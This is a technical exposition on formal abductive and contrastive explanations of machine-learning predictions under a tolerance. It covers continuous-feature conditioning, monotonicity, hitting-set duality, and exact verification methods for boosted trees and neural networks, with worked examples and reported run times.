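The instance is again (1, 1), with an output of 1. If the tolerance is 0.2, outputs from 0.8 to 1.2 are similar. Where they apply, the formula x₂ + 1 gives at least 1.5 and x₂ − 2 gives less than −1.5, so neither produces a similar output. The output is therefore similar exactly when x₁ is between 0.8 and 1.2, whatever x₂ is.

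| Features fixed | What can still vary | E[σ \| S] |
|---|---|---|
| none | both features | 0.2 |
| 1 | feature 2, with the output always 1 | 1 |
| 2 | feature 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 2 | nothing | 1 |

The value 0.2 is the length of the similar range, 0.4, divided by the length of the whole range, 2. It equals the tolerance δ only because the similar range is 2δ long and the whole range has length 2.

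Feature 1 alone is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive explanation. Features 1 and 2 together are a weak explanation of both kinds. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues reach the same answer for any tolerance below 1/4, but they say the output is then similar only when feature 1 equals 1. That is true only at a tolerance of 0. At a tolerance of 0.2, an input with x₁ = 0.9 also has a similar output.

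At a tolerance of 0, the four expected values are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Two of them are 0 even though v is in every slice and is always similar to itself, because v is one point among infinitely many and has probability zero. With finitely many equally likely inputs, v alone would keep the expected value above 0.

### Fixing a continuous feature at an exact value

The same fact is also a problem for the definition itself. The usual formula for the probability of A given B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B. But the probability that a continuous feature equals exactly 1 is zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero.

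Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, explain the standard solution, which uses densities. A density describes how thickly probability is spread around each value, and the area under it over an interval is the probability of that interval. To fix the features in S, we divide the joint density of all the features by the density of the features in S alone:

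density of the free features, given v's values on S = joint density at those values ÷ density of S at v

If the features are independent, the result is the ordinary density of the free features, so we can set the features in S to their values from v and average over the others, as Létoffé and colleagues do. For feature 2 in the model above, this means setting x₂ to 1, integrating σ over x₁ from −1/2 to 3/2, and dividing by 2. The integral is 0.4, so the expected value is 0.2. If the features depend on one another, the conditional density gives some free values more weight than others.

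We can also understand the rule by requiring feature 1 to be near 1 and then narrowing the range. If x₁ is within 0.1 of 1, every output is between 0.9 and 1.1, so the probability of similarity is 1 at a tolerance of 0.2. It stays at 1 as the range shrinks, which matches the result of setting x₁ to 1 directly.

The result can depend on the shape of the shrinking region, though. Suppose two independent features are uniform between 0 and 1, and we want the probability that x₂ is below 1/2 given that x₁ = 0. If we use a strip where x₁ is at most h, the answer is 1/2 for every h. A wedge where x₁ is at most h times x₂ gives 1/4 for every h, because the wedge is thinner where x₂ is small. Both regions shrink to the line x₁ = 0 as h approaches 0. Yan and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by conditioning on the variable, here feature 1, instead of on an isolated event of probability zero. Ranges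 of that variable are then the natural regions to shrink, which gives 1/2.

Even then, probability theory doesn't determine the answer at every value. In one example, Yan and colleagues replace the conditional distribution for a waiting time of exactly 42 with an arbitrary one. The result is still a valid conditional distribution, because that waiting time has probability zero and the replacement changes no overall probability.

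This matters when the tolerance is 0. In the continuous model, setting x₁ to exactly 1 guarantees an output of exactly 1, so the expected value is 1. But if x₁ can take any value in a range around 1, the probability that it is exactly 1 is zero, so the expected value is 0 and stays 0 as the range shrinks. Both answers fit the general theory of conditional probability, since they differ at only one value of feature 1. An explanation concerns what happens when the features in S keep their exact values, so direct substitution is the right choice, and the definition needs to specify it.

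### "Almost surely" and "always"

With continuous features, an expected value of 1 means that the outputs in the slice are *almost surely* similar, which means similar with probability 1. Some outputs can still be dissimilar, as long as their total probability is zero.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) state in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that the expected value of σ over a set of inputs is 1 exactly when σ equals 1 for every input in the set. They assume discrete features, and a footnote adds that real-valued features would change only the formulas for expected value and probability. But with real-valued features, the equivalence can also fail. The December 2024 definitions have the same gap, because the text describes an abductive explanation as covering every point while the formula requires only an expected value of 1. Their 2026 overview avoids the problem by defining the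 explanations with "for every input" and "for some input".

An example with two independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, shows the gap. Let f(x) = x₁ if x₂ = 0, and f(x) = 0 otherwise. The function jumps only on the line x₂ = 0, which has probability zero because it has no area. The table gives the results at a tolerance of 1/2 for two instances, both with output 0.

| Features fixed | v = (1, 1): E[σ \| S] | v = (1, 1): every output similar? | v = (0, 0): E[σ \| S] | v = (0, 0): every output similar? |
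|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | no | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 1/2 | no |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | yes | 1 | yes |

For the instance (1, 1), changing feature 2 from 1 to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. Yet the expected-value definition gives the empty set as the abductive explanation and no contrastive explanation, as if the output could not change. If every input has to pass the similarity test, {2} is both the only abductive and the only contrastive explanation.

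For the instance (0, 0), the empty set is a weak abductive explanation but {2} is not, even though fixing a feature only removes inputs from the slice. With nothing fixed, the line x₂ = 0 has probability zero. Once we fix x₂ at 0, the line is the entire slice, and half of its outputs are dissimilar. Adding a feature can also break the contrastive condition, which {1} meets but {1, 2} does not. Neither can happen when the condition covers every input.

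The expected-value version can accept too many weak abductive explanations and miss some weak contrastive ones, but it never makes the opposite errors. If every output in a slice is similar, the expected value is 1, so a value below 1 guarantees that the slice contains a dissimilar output.

Even an ordinary decision tree can define a function with a jump on a single line. Suppose a lender's tree treats savings as a number from 0 to 100,000 dollars and offers a smaller loan to anyone who fails the test "savings above 0". If we model savings as uniform over that range, having exactly 0 dollars has probability zero, so the smaller loan doesn't affect the expected value. But many real applicants have no savings, and a distribution that gives the value 0 its own positive probability would count them.

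### When continuity closes the gap

For many models the two versions do agree. Three conditions are enough:

- f is continuous on the slice, so a small enough change in the input changes the output by as little as we like.
- The density of the free features is positive throughout the slice.
- "Similar" means that the output differs from f(v) by *at most* δ.

Suppose some input in the slice has a dissimilar output, for example one that differs from f(v) by δ + 0.01. By continuity, the output changes by less than 0.01 within a small region around that input, so every output in the region differs from f(v) by more than δ. Because the density is positive, the region has positive probability, and the expected value is below 1. An expected value of 1 therefore rules out every input with a dissimilar output, including isolated ones.

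The density needs to be positive because a continuous function could otherwise differ from f(v) by more than the tolerance in a region with probability zero. It also matters that "similar" means a difference of at most the tolerance. Suppose there is a single feature between −1 and 1, with f(x) = 1 − x² and v = 1, so f(v) = 0. The output differs from f(v) by exactly 1 at x = 0 and by less everywhere else. With a tolerance of 1, every output is similar and the two versions agree. If "similar" instead meant a difference of *less* than 1, the input 0 would be dissimilar but would have probability zero. The empty set would then pass the expected-value test but fail the test that requires every input to give a similar output.

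The two versions can agree even when the model isn't continuous. The model above with two continuous features jumps at x₁ = 1/2, but the two versions agree on it at every tolerance. Each of its three formulas is continuous and applies to a whole region, so a dissimilar output can't occur only at an isolated point or along a line. The same reasoning covers regression trees, provided that no leaf is limited to a single value of a continuous feature, as in the savings example. Linear models and neural networks built from continuous functions meet the continuity condition.

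For such models, the choice of version doesn't change the explanations if the density is positive. It does matter for finding them, because an expected value of 1 has to be established exactly. Refaeli and colleagues calculate the largest rise and fall in the output, which are enough to determine whether the expected value is 1 without using any distribution.

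## Which guarantees remain when every output must be similar?

The similarity predicate σ is a two-class classifier that always puts the instance v in class 1. A set S keeps the output of f within the tolerance throughout its slice exactly when it keeps σ at 1. So the explanations of f(v) with a tolerance are the exact explanations of σ at v. Any result about exact explanations that holds for every classifier therefore applies to them.

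In their December 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues use this argument to extend one such result, the hitting-set duality, from classifiers to regression. The argument doesn't depend on how σ is defined, so it also covers tests based on an interval, a minimum confidence or a reject zone, as long as v itself passes the test.

### Fixing or freeing more features

Both conditions are monotone, meaning that once a set meets one of them, every larger set does too. If S is a weak abductive explanation, adding features to it only removes inputs from its slice, and the inputs that remain still have similar outputs. If S is a weak contrastive explanation, some change to its features makes the output dissimilar, and that change is still possible when more features are free to vary.

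The contrastive case works because free features may change but don't have to. For example, let f(x) = 3x₁ − 3x₂, with v = (1, 1) and a tolerance δ of 2. Switching either feature to 0 changes the output by 3, but switching both leaves it at 0. The set {1, 2} is still a weak contrastive explanation, because freeing both features allows only one to change.

The expected-value version, E[σ | S] = 1, is monotone whenever v has positive probability. Every slice contains v, so every slice also has positive probability. If dissimilar outputs have probability zero in one slice, they have probability zero in any smaller slice inside it. With continuous features, v has probability zero and monotonicity can fail, as with the model that jumps on the line x₂ = 0. To guarantee it, we then need the "for every input" version or a condition such as continuity. Monotonicity can also fail with a threshold below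 1, because the average over part of a slice can be lower than the average over the whole.

Monotonicity reduces the number of checks needed to test minimality. A set of ten features has 1,023 proper subsets, but *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that we need to check only the ten that leave out a single feature. If any proper subset qualified, at least one of those ten would contain it and would qualify too.

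The complement rule from the original definitions also still holds. A set of features S is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when F \ S is not a weak abductive explanation, because fixing the features in F \ S either guarantees a similar output or allows a dissimilar one.

### Hitting sets

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. It is minimal if removing any element means it is no longer a hitting set. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the abductive explanations of a classifier's output are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

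As an example with a tolerance, suppose a model predicts a monthly heating bill of 100 euros for a house with loft insulation (feature 1), double glazing (feature 2), south-facing windows (feature 3) and draught seals (feature 4). Losing them raises the bill by 40, 30, 20 and 10 euros respectively, and the increases add up. The tolerance is 45 euros, so no single loss makes the bill dissimilar, but some pairs do. The contrastive explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. The abductive explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. The table gives the features that each pair of explanations shares:

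| Abductive explanation | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {1, 4} | {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 1, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2, 3 |

No cell is empty, so each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Each abductive explanation is also a minimal set with this property. For instance, removing feature 4 from {2, 3, 4} would leave it with no feature in common with {1, 4}.

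The general proof needs only monotonicity and the complement rule. Let S be any set of features.

- If S misses some contrastive explanation entirely, that explanation lies inside F \ S. By monotonicity F \ S is then a weak contrastive explanation, so S is not a weak abductive one.
- If S is not a weak abductive explanation, F \ S is a weak contrastive one. We can remove features from F \ S until it is minimal, which gives a contrastive explanation that S misses.

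The weak abductive explanations are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal ones are the minimal hitting sets. Swapping "abductive" and "contrastive" in the proof gives the reverse result. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) uses a similar proof, first showing that every hitting set of one kind of explanation is a weak explanation of the other kind.

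Ignatiev and colleagues instead derived the theorem from Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. In this translation, each feature is a component that "works" if it keeps its value from v, and a dissimilar output is the observed fault. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of components that can't all be working, given the fault. A contrastive explanation is a diagnosis, a minimal set of components whose failure could account for the fault.

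Any relaxation that breaks monotonicity also breaks duality. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) states that each implies the other. Duality implies monotonicity because if a set T contains an abductive explanation, that explanation hits every contrastive explanation, and so T does too. F \ T then contains no contrastive explanation, so it isn't a weak contrastive explanation, which makes T a weak abductive explanation.

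If the tolerance δ is so large that every output is within δ of f(v), σ is constant even when f isn't. Papers on classifiers usually assume that the model isn't constant, but that assumption doesn't rule out a constant σ. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, confirm that duality still holds in the equivalent case of a constant classifier. There is no contrastive explanation, and the only abductive explanation is the empty set, which trivially hits every contrastive explanation because there are none.

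Duality also gives a way to find a smallest abductive explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* describes a procedure that keeps a list of feature sets, each of which can make the output dissimilar, and repeatedly tests a smallest hitting set of the list. If the test fails, it adds the features that changed in the counterexample. For the heating bill, it could run as follows, if we reduce each counterexample to a contrastive explanation before adding it:

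1. The list is empty, so test the empty set. It fails, and we add {1, 4}.
2. Test {1}. It fails, and we add {2, 3}.
3. Test {1, 2}. It passes, because features 3 and 4 can raise the bill by only 30 euros.

Every weak abductive explanation must contain a feature from {1, 4} and one from {2, 3}. These sets don't overlap, so it needs at least two features. {1, 2} is therefore a smallest explanation, and proving this doesn't require the other two contrastive explanations.

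### One check per feature

If any subset-minimal explanation will do, we can use the simpler deletion procedure of Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, which starts with the full set and tries to drop each feature in turn. This is how it runs on the heating bill, in numerical order, keeping a feature whenever the rise could otherwise exceed 45 euros:

| Feature tried | Features free during the check | Largest rise in the bill | Decision |
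|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | drop |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 70 | keep |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 60 | keep |
| 4 | 1, 4 | 50 | keep |

The result is {2, 3, 4}. In the opposite order, the procedure drops features 4 and 3, which gives the shorter explanation {1, 2}. Both explanations are subset-minimal, but the order determines which one we get. In this example, dropping the features with the smallest effects first gives the shorter one.

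The final set is a weak abductive explanation because the procedure drops a feature only when the remaining set still qualifies. Minimality depends on monotonicity. Suppose we kept feature 3 because the set we had at that point failed without it. Later steps can only remove features, so the final set without feature 3 is a subset of the set that failed, and it must fail too. We therefore need to check each feature only once.

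The same procedure finds a contrastive explanation if we change the check. If some output is dissimilar, the procedure starts with the full set of features and drops a feature whenever changing the remaining features can still make the output dissimilar. In the heating example, checking the features in numerical order gives {2, 3}. Either version can also start from any smaller set that already qualifies.

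With thousands of features, even one check per feature can be too many. Izza and Marques-Silva use binary search to reduce the number of checks for contrastive explanations. If we free the features in a fixed order, the feature that first makes a dissimilar output possible belongs in the explanation, and we can discard all the features after it. By monotonicity, a dissimilar output stays possible as we free more features, so binary search can find this feature in about ten checks for 1,000 features. We then repeat the search among the earlier features, with the feature we just found still free. Finding an explanation with two features takes at most about 30 checks.

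Contrastive explanations are often short. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, explained 3,755 predictions of boosted-tree classifiers. The contrastive explanations had 2.0 features on average, and the abductive ones had 9.0. Those figures are for exact classes. The time a single check takes depends on the model and the solver.

### Which features are relevant?

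A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation. The contrastive explanations contain the same features. An abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, so removing feature i from it leaves some contrastive explanation unhit. That contrastive explanation must contain i, since i was the only feature hitting it. The same argument shows that every feature in a contrastive explanation also occurs in an abductive one. In the heating example, draught seals have the smallest effect but are still relevant, and they occur in explanations of both kinds, {2, 3, 4} and {1, 4}.

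Létoffé and colleagues call the remaining features irrelevant. With a tolerance, an irrelevant feature can still affect the output. In the linear model with weights 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, features 3 and 4 are irrelevant at a tolerance of 1.5, but together they can lower the output by the full 1.5. In any model, irrelevant features can't change the output by more than the tolerance while the relevant features stay fixed, because the set of all relevant features contains an abductive explanation and is therefore a weak abductive explanation.

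### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input close to v that has a dissimilar output. A constrained adversarial example must also agree with v on certain features. If we put no limit on the distance from v, S is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when there is an adversarial example that agrees with v on every feature outside S. This restates the definition, so tools that search for adversarial examples can carry out the checks in the deletion procedure, as long as they let us fix features.

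If the search has a distance limit, the explanations must use the same limit. Izza and Marques-Silva give a classifier with three real-valued features that returns class 1 if x₁ is strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. The instance is (1, 1, 1). Without a limit, any feature can change the class on its own, so the only abductive explanation is all three features together. If the changes to the features can total at most 1, only feature 1 can change the class, by falling to 0 or rising to 2. Feature 1 is then the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one.

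Counting the changed features is not enough to identify a contrastive explanation. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) includes a proposition that a set is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when an adversarial example exists within a distance equal to the set's size, where distance is the number of features that differ from v. The heating model is a counterexample. Losing loft insulation and draught seals changes two features and makes the bill dissimilar, but {3, 4}, which also has two features, is not a weak contrastive explanation. The proof shows only that *some* set of that size is a weak contrastive explanation. The size of a smallest contrastive explanation is therefore the smallest number of changes in any adversarial example, which is two in this case.

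### Explaining another input in the slice

When outputs must be exactly equal, a set S that guarantees the output at v also guarantees the output at every other input x in the slice, because x has the same slice and the same output. This can fail when outputs only need to be within a tolerance δ, because two outputs that are each within δ of f(v) can differ from each other by as much as 2δ if one is above f(v) and the other below.

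For example, suppose another heating model predicts 200 euros for any uninsulated house. For an insulated house, it predicts 80 euros in a mild winter, 100 in a normal one and 120 in a harsh one. With a tolerance of 20 euros, insulation alone explains the 100-euro prediction, since every prediction for an insulated house is within 20 euros of it. Insulation alone doesn't explain the 80-euro prediction, because a harsh winter would raise the bill by 40 euros, or the 120-euro prediction, because a mild winter would lower it by 40. Explanations of those two predictions must also include the winter.

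We can still reuse the explanation for other inputs in the slice if we double the tolerance, since no two outputs in the slice differ by more than 2δ. Alternatively, we can require the highest and lowest outputs in the slice to differ by at most δ. The explanation then works at the original tolerance for every input in the slice, though it may need more features to meet this stricter condition.

A tolerance can break results that connect explanations of two different inputs. For exact classes, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* proves that if changing the features in a contrastive explanation C turns v into an input y with a different class, then y has an abductive explanation that includes all of C. This fails for f(x) = x₁ + x₂ when each feature is 0 or 1, v = (0, 0) and the tolerance is 1. Only y = (1, 1), with an output of 2, is dissimilar to v, so C = {1, 2}. But fixing either feature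 of y at 1 keeps the output at 1 or 2, within 1 of f(y). The abductive explanations of f(y) are therefore {1} and {2}, and neither includes all of C.

The proof fails because an output of 1 is similar to both 0 and 2, whereas an input can't belong to two classes. In a footnote, Ignatiev and colleagues write that their ideas extend to regression. This result extends if we keep the σ defined at v and ask what guarantees that the output stays dissimilar to f(v). Only (1, 1) meets that condition, so both features are needed and the explanation is {1, 2}, as the theorem requires. Using f(y) as the reference output instead would replace σ with a different classifier.

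### When a similar score changes the decision

A small change in a score can change the class. Suppose a lender approves applicants with a score of at least 0.50, and one applicant scores 0.55. With a tolerance δ of 0.1, any score from 0.45 to 0.65 counts as similar. An explanation can guarantee a similar score without guaranteeing approval, since a score of 0.46 is similar but leads to rejection. A contrastive explanation may also name changes that don't affect the decision, such as changes that raise the score to 0.70, which is dissimilar but still leads to approval.

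The tolerance guarantees the class only if it is smaller than the score's distance from the cut-off, which is 0.05 here. With a tolerance of 0.04, the score can't fall below 0.51. A tolerance of exactly 0.05 also guarantees the class, but only because the lender approves a score of 0.50. Izza and Marques-Silva raised the same concern in 2023 about a definition of robustness that allows small differences in a classifier's predicted values.

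An explanation found at a looser tolerance may still guarantee the class. If the score can fall by at most 0.03 within the explanation's slice, approval is certain even though the tolerance allows a fall of 0.1. Only the largest fall matters for this applicant, not the largest rise.

If the model scores several classes and picks the highest, the limit on the tolerance is tighter. Suppose the scores are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08. The top class leads by 0.08, but a tolerance of 0.05 on each score allows 0.45, 0.47 and 0.08, which changes the class. One score can fall while the other rises, so the tolerance has to be less than half the lead to keep the class unchanged.

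No single positive tolerance is safe for every applicant, because some may score arbitrarily close to the cut-off. A simple solution is to count an output as similar only if it is within δ of f(v) *and* leads to the same decision. For the applicant who scored 0.55, the similar scores are then 0.50 to 0.65. This combined test is still a two-class classifier that puts v in class 1, so monotonicity, duality and the deletion procedure still apply.

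## How can similarity be certified for every input?

A slice usually contains too many inputs to test one by one. Exact methods instead search the slice for a counterexample, an input that agrees with v on S but has a dissimilar output. If they prove that none exists, S is a weak abductive explanation. If they find one, S doesn't qualify, and the features on which the counterexample differs from v form a weak contrastive explanation.

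With a tolerance δ, the search covers outputs above f(v) + δ and outputs below f(v) − δ. The deletion procedure repeats this search for each feature, so its running time depends mainly on how hard a single search is.

A faster approach is to calculate bounds on the output. If the bounds lie within the tolerance, S passes. If they don't, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may be wider than the true range of outputs. A check is *sound* if every set it accepts qualifies, and *complete* if it accepts every set that qualifies. The deletion procedure can use a sound but incomplete check, as long as it keeps a feature whenever the result is inconclusive. The final set is then still a weak abductive explanation, but it may include features it doesn't need. A contrastive explanation requires an actual counterexample, which an inconclusive result doesn't provide.

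### Why boosted trees are hard to check

A single regression tree is easy to check. We compare f(v) with the value of every leaf that an input in the slice can reach. A boosted model adds up leaf values from many trees, and the same input must reach all of those leaves.

Suppose one tree returns 100 if income is above 2,000 dollars and 0 otherwise, and a second tree does the reverse. Their total is always 100, because every income reaches the high leaf in exactly one tree. Adding the lowest leaves and then the highest gives a wider range, 0 to 200, because it includes combinations of leaves that no income can reach. With a hundred trees, there can be an enormous number of such combinations to rule out.

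Audemard and colleagues prove that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a set of conditions keeps a boosted tree's output within a given interval. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that we can check quickly. Here the proof is a counterexample, which we check by running the model on it. We know of no comparably short proof for every "yes" answer. "Complete" means that every other coNP problem can be translated into this one, so a fast algorithm for all boosted trees would solve all those problems quickly too. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. The result concerns the worst case, though, and many real models are much easier.

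### Finding an explanation in two passes

The generation algorithm of Audemard and colleagues starts with all the conditions that describe the instance and runs the deletion procedure twice. The first pass uses a fast, incomplete test adapted from earlier work on boosted classifiers and often removes many conditions. The second pass tries to delete each remaining condition using an exact test, so the final explanation is subset-minimal. If we interrupt the algorithm, the current set is still a weak abductive explanation.

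The exact test uses mixed-integer linear programming, which solves systems of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has a 0-or-1 variable for each condition in the model and for each leaf. Its constraints do the following:

- rule out contradictory conditions
- fix the conditions in the candidate explanation
- select one leaf in each tree, consistent with the conditions
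- add up the selected leaves to give the output
- require the output to fall outside the interval

If the constraints have no solution, there is no counterexample and the candidate passes.

The last constraint, as the paper writes it, also treats an output exactly at a limit as outside the interval, although the definition counts it as inside. In the paper's loan example, both explanations for the interval from 1,750 to 2,250 dollars allow an output of exactly 2,250, so the program would reject them. Widening the interval very slightly solves the problem.

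### Finding the narrowest interval

Conversely, the evaluation algorithm takes an explanation and finds the narrowest interval that contains every output in its slice. Deciding whether a given interval contains them all is coNP-complete too, so this algorithm also relies on a solver. It finds each end of the interval by binary search.

For example, suppose the lowest leaves add up to 0 and a known input in the slice has an output of 800. The lowest output is then between 0 and 800, so the solver searches for an input with an output of 400 or less. If it finds one with an output of 150, the lowest output is between 0 and 150, and the next search is for 75 or less. If that search finds none, the lowest output is between 75 and 150. In the experiments, the search stops once the gap is below 0.01. If we stop it sooner, the interval may be too wide, but it still contains every output. The distances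 from f(v) to the two ends of the interval are the largest fall and the largest rise, and d(S) is the greater of the two.

### Run times and time-outs

Audemard and colleagues allowed 15 minutes to generate each explanation and 10 minutes to find each end of its interval. The table covers six of the ten datasets and gives the average time for the runs that finished and the number of time-outs out of 100 instances. Each model contains 100 trees.

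| Dataset | Conditions in the model | Generation, tolerance 0.5% | Generation, tolerance 2.5% | Evaluation, tolerance 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aerofoil noise | 149 | 1.2 s | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| steel industry energy use | 533 | 1.5 s | 1.6 s | 1.9 s |
| bike sharing, daily | 618 | 1.8 s | 4.0 s | 61.9 s |
| house prices | 897 | 5.9 s | 72.2 s | 52.0 s |
| credit card fraud | 1,506 | 216 s, 4 time-outs | 770 s, 90 time-outs | 806 s, 97 time-outs |
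| video game statistics | 1,378 | 4.8 s, 98 time-outs | 100 time-outs | 100 time-outs |

The four other datasets had no time-outs at these tolerances, and generation took at most 2.5 seconds on average. Despite the worst-case result, the exact method is practical for models with up to about 900 conditions, but it often fails on the two models with more than 1,300.

A looser tolerance can make an explanation much slower to find, because the algorithm can remove more conditions and each removal enlarges the slice that the next check has to cover. For credit card fraud, raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 2.5% increased time-outs from 4 to 90.

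The explanations are often much shorter than the full description of the instance. For credit card fraud, the description has 56.0 conditions on average, and the explanations have 25.7 at a tolerance of 0.5% and 18.8 at 2.5%. For hourly bike sharing, 3.7 conditions out of 20.0 are enough at 0.5%. (The paper's text attributes these last figures to the daily data, but its results table gives them for the hourly data.)

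For the video game data, the table gives an average of 15.6 conditions at 2.5%, although every run timed out. This average must come from interrupted runs, so the explanations are valid but may not be minimal. The model also predicts worse than a constant equal to the average target value would.

### Adding up deviations in neural additive models

A neural additive model avoids much of this difficulty. In its simplest form, it has a small neural network, called a component, for each feature and adds up their outputs. No two components share a feature, so they can all reach their highest values for the same input. The largest rise in the total is therefore the sum of the components' largest rises, and the same is true of falls.

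Refaeli and colleagues turn this into a test for regression. We add up the largest rises of all the components whose features are free, then their largest falls, and accept the set if each sum is at most δ. (In the paper, the formula for these deviations holds fixed the features it is supposed to free, which must be a slip.)

For example, suppose a model has three features and a tolerance of 6:

| Feature | Largest rise | Largest fall |
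|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |

If features 2 and 3 are free, the output can rise or fall by at most 6, so {1} is an abductive explanation. We need to sum rises and falls separately, because adding the larger deviation for each feature would give 5 + 5 = 10 and lead us to wrongly reject {1}.

The deletion procedure might miss this explanation. If it first frees the feature with the smallest maximum deviation, it frees feature 1 and then can't free either of the others. The result is {2, 3}, which is subset-minimal but not smallest. In the heating example, however, the same ordering gave the shorter explanation.

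A two-class model has only one limit, because only changes towards the other class matter. Freeing the features with the smallest such changes first therefore frees as many as possible. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) finds a smallest explanation for classifiers whose components share no features. After the method bounds each component, the number of further checks grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

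### When components share features

Refaeli and colleagues also allow components with several features, which usually makes the models more accurate but complicates the check. In one of their examples, the instance is (1, 0, 1) and two components share feature 2. With features 1 and 3 fixed, the values are:

| Feature 2 | First component | Second component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as in v | −2 | 3 | 1 |
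| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The output is 1 whether feature 2 is 0 or 1, so {1, 3} is a weak abductive explanation at any tolerance. But the first component can rise by 5 and the second can fall by 5. The test adds up the rises and falls separately, so it rejects {1, 3} at any tolerance below 5. It treats feature 2 as if it could be 1 in one component and 0 in the other, much as adding up the lowest leaves of two trees combines leaves that require different incomes.

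This stricter test is sound because the combinations it considers include every real input. But the smallest explanation it finds may be larger than the true smallest one. It also can't establish a contrastive explanation, since the combination that breaks the tolerance may not correspond to any real input.

We can make the test exact again by merging components that share features into one group. This is practical only if the groups stay small, because each extra feature in a group doubles the number of sets of free features to analyse. Small components can still form a large group if they overlap in a long chain, so limiting the size of each component isn't enough. Refaeli and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, finding a smallest explanation takes exponentially many checks in the worst case even with such a limit.

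Their algorithm uses a neural network verifier to find a lower and an upper bound on each deviation. It then solves two mixed-integer programs. The one with the upper bounds gives an explanation that is guaranteed to pass, and the one with the lower bounds gives a lower limit on the size of any passing explanation. If the explanation's size equals that limit, it is a smallest one. Otherwise the algorithm narrows the bounds and tries again.

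The main experiments report classification accuracy on all nine datasets, including California house prices, a common regression benchmark. An appendix describes the regression test as an extension but gives no results for it. For classification with small merged groups, the explanations were shorter on average than those from the deletion procedure on every dataset. On German credit data, they contained 31% of the features instead of 66% and took 216 seconds instead of 3,064. The stricter test was often fast too, but its explanations weren't reliably shorter. On the COMPAS criminal-justice data, it took 26 seconds instead of 2,805 and gave explanations of about the same size.

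### Verifiers for general neural networks

In a general neural network, the features interact throughout, so there are no separate components to add up. A verifier takes a range for each feature and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in those ranges. One simple method passes the ranges through the network one layer at a time.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, work through a small network with the instance (0, 1, 1), fixing features 2 and 3 and letting feature 1 vary from 0 to 1. One neuron computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Propagating such bounds through the network gives a range of 46 to 55 for one of the outputs. That output is 46 at the instance, so it can change by at most 9. Their example is a classifier, but if this output were a predicted price, {2, 3} would be a weak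 abductive explanation at a tolerance of 9.

These ranges are exact because all the weights are positive. With mixed signs, the calculation can combine extreme values of several neurons that no single input produces together, which makes the range too wide. Complete verifiers split the problem into cases and bound each one until they reach a definite answer. For general networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so proving that none exists is as hard as it is for boosted trees.

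Early exact methods could explain only networks with a few tens of neurons, according to *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Meanwhile, verifiers had become good at the related problem of checking robustness, which means determining whether any input within a set distance of v changes the output. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) adds the same distance limit to the definitions of both kinds of explanation. A robustness verifier that lets us fix features can then carry out each check in the deletion procedure. Wu and colleagues took a similar approach in *VeriX*, which could explain networks with a few hundred neurons.

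*VeriX* also covers regression by replacing the same-class test with a tolerance, and Bassan and colleagues extend their own method in the same way. To save time, they merge neurons that behave alike. The smaller network returns an interval that contains the original network's output, so any set that passes on the smaller network also passes on the original. If a set fails, they restore some of the neurons and try again. If they continue up to the original network and use a complete verifier, the resulting explanation is subset-minimal.

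### Freeing many features at once

Checking one feature at a time is slow for images. *VeriX+*, introduced in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), uses binary search to free features in groups. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reuses work from earlier checks, but works only for classifiers with a simple feedforward structure.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the individual checks. We can't free every feature that passes on its own, because two such features may change the output together. *FAME* therefore bounds how much each feature can reduce the predicted class's lead over each other class, in a form that allows the reductions to be added up.

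In one of their examples, the predicted class has a guaranteed lead of 10 over class 1 and 20 over class 2:

| Feature | Lead over class 1 lost, at most | Lead over class 2 lost, at most | Largest share of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

*FAME* first frees feature 3, which uses the smallest share. It can then free feature 1, which brings the total losses to 5 and 11. Freeing feature 2 as well could reduce the 10-point lead over class 1 by 12 points, so feature 2 stays fixed.

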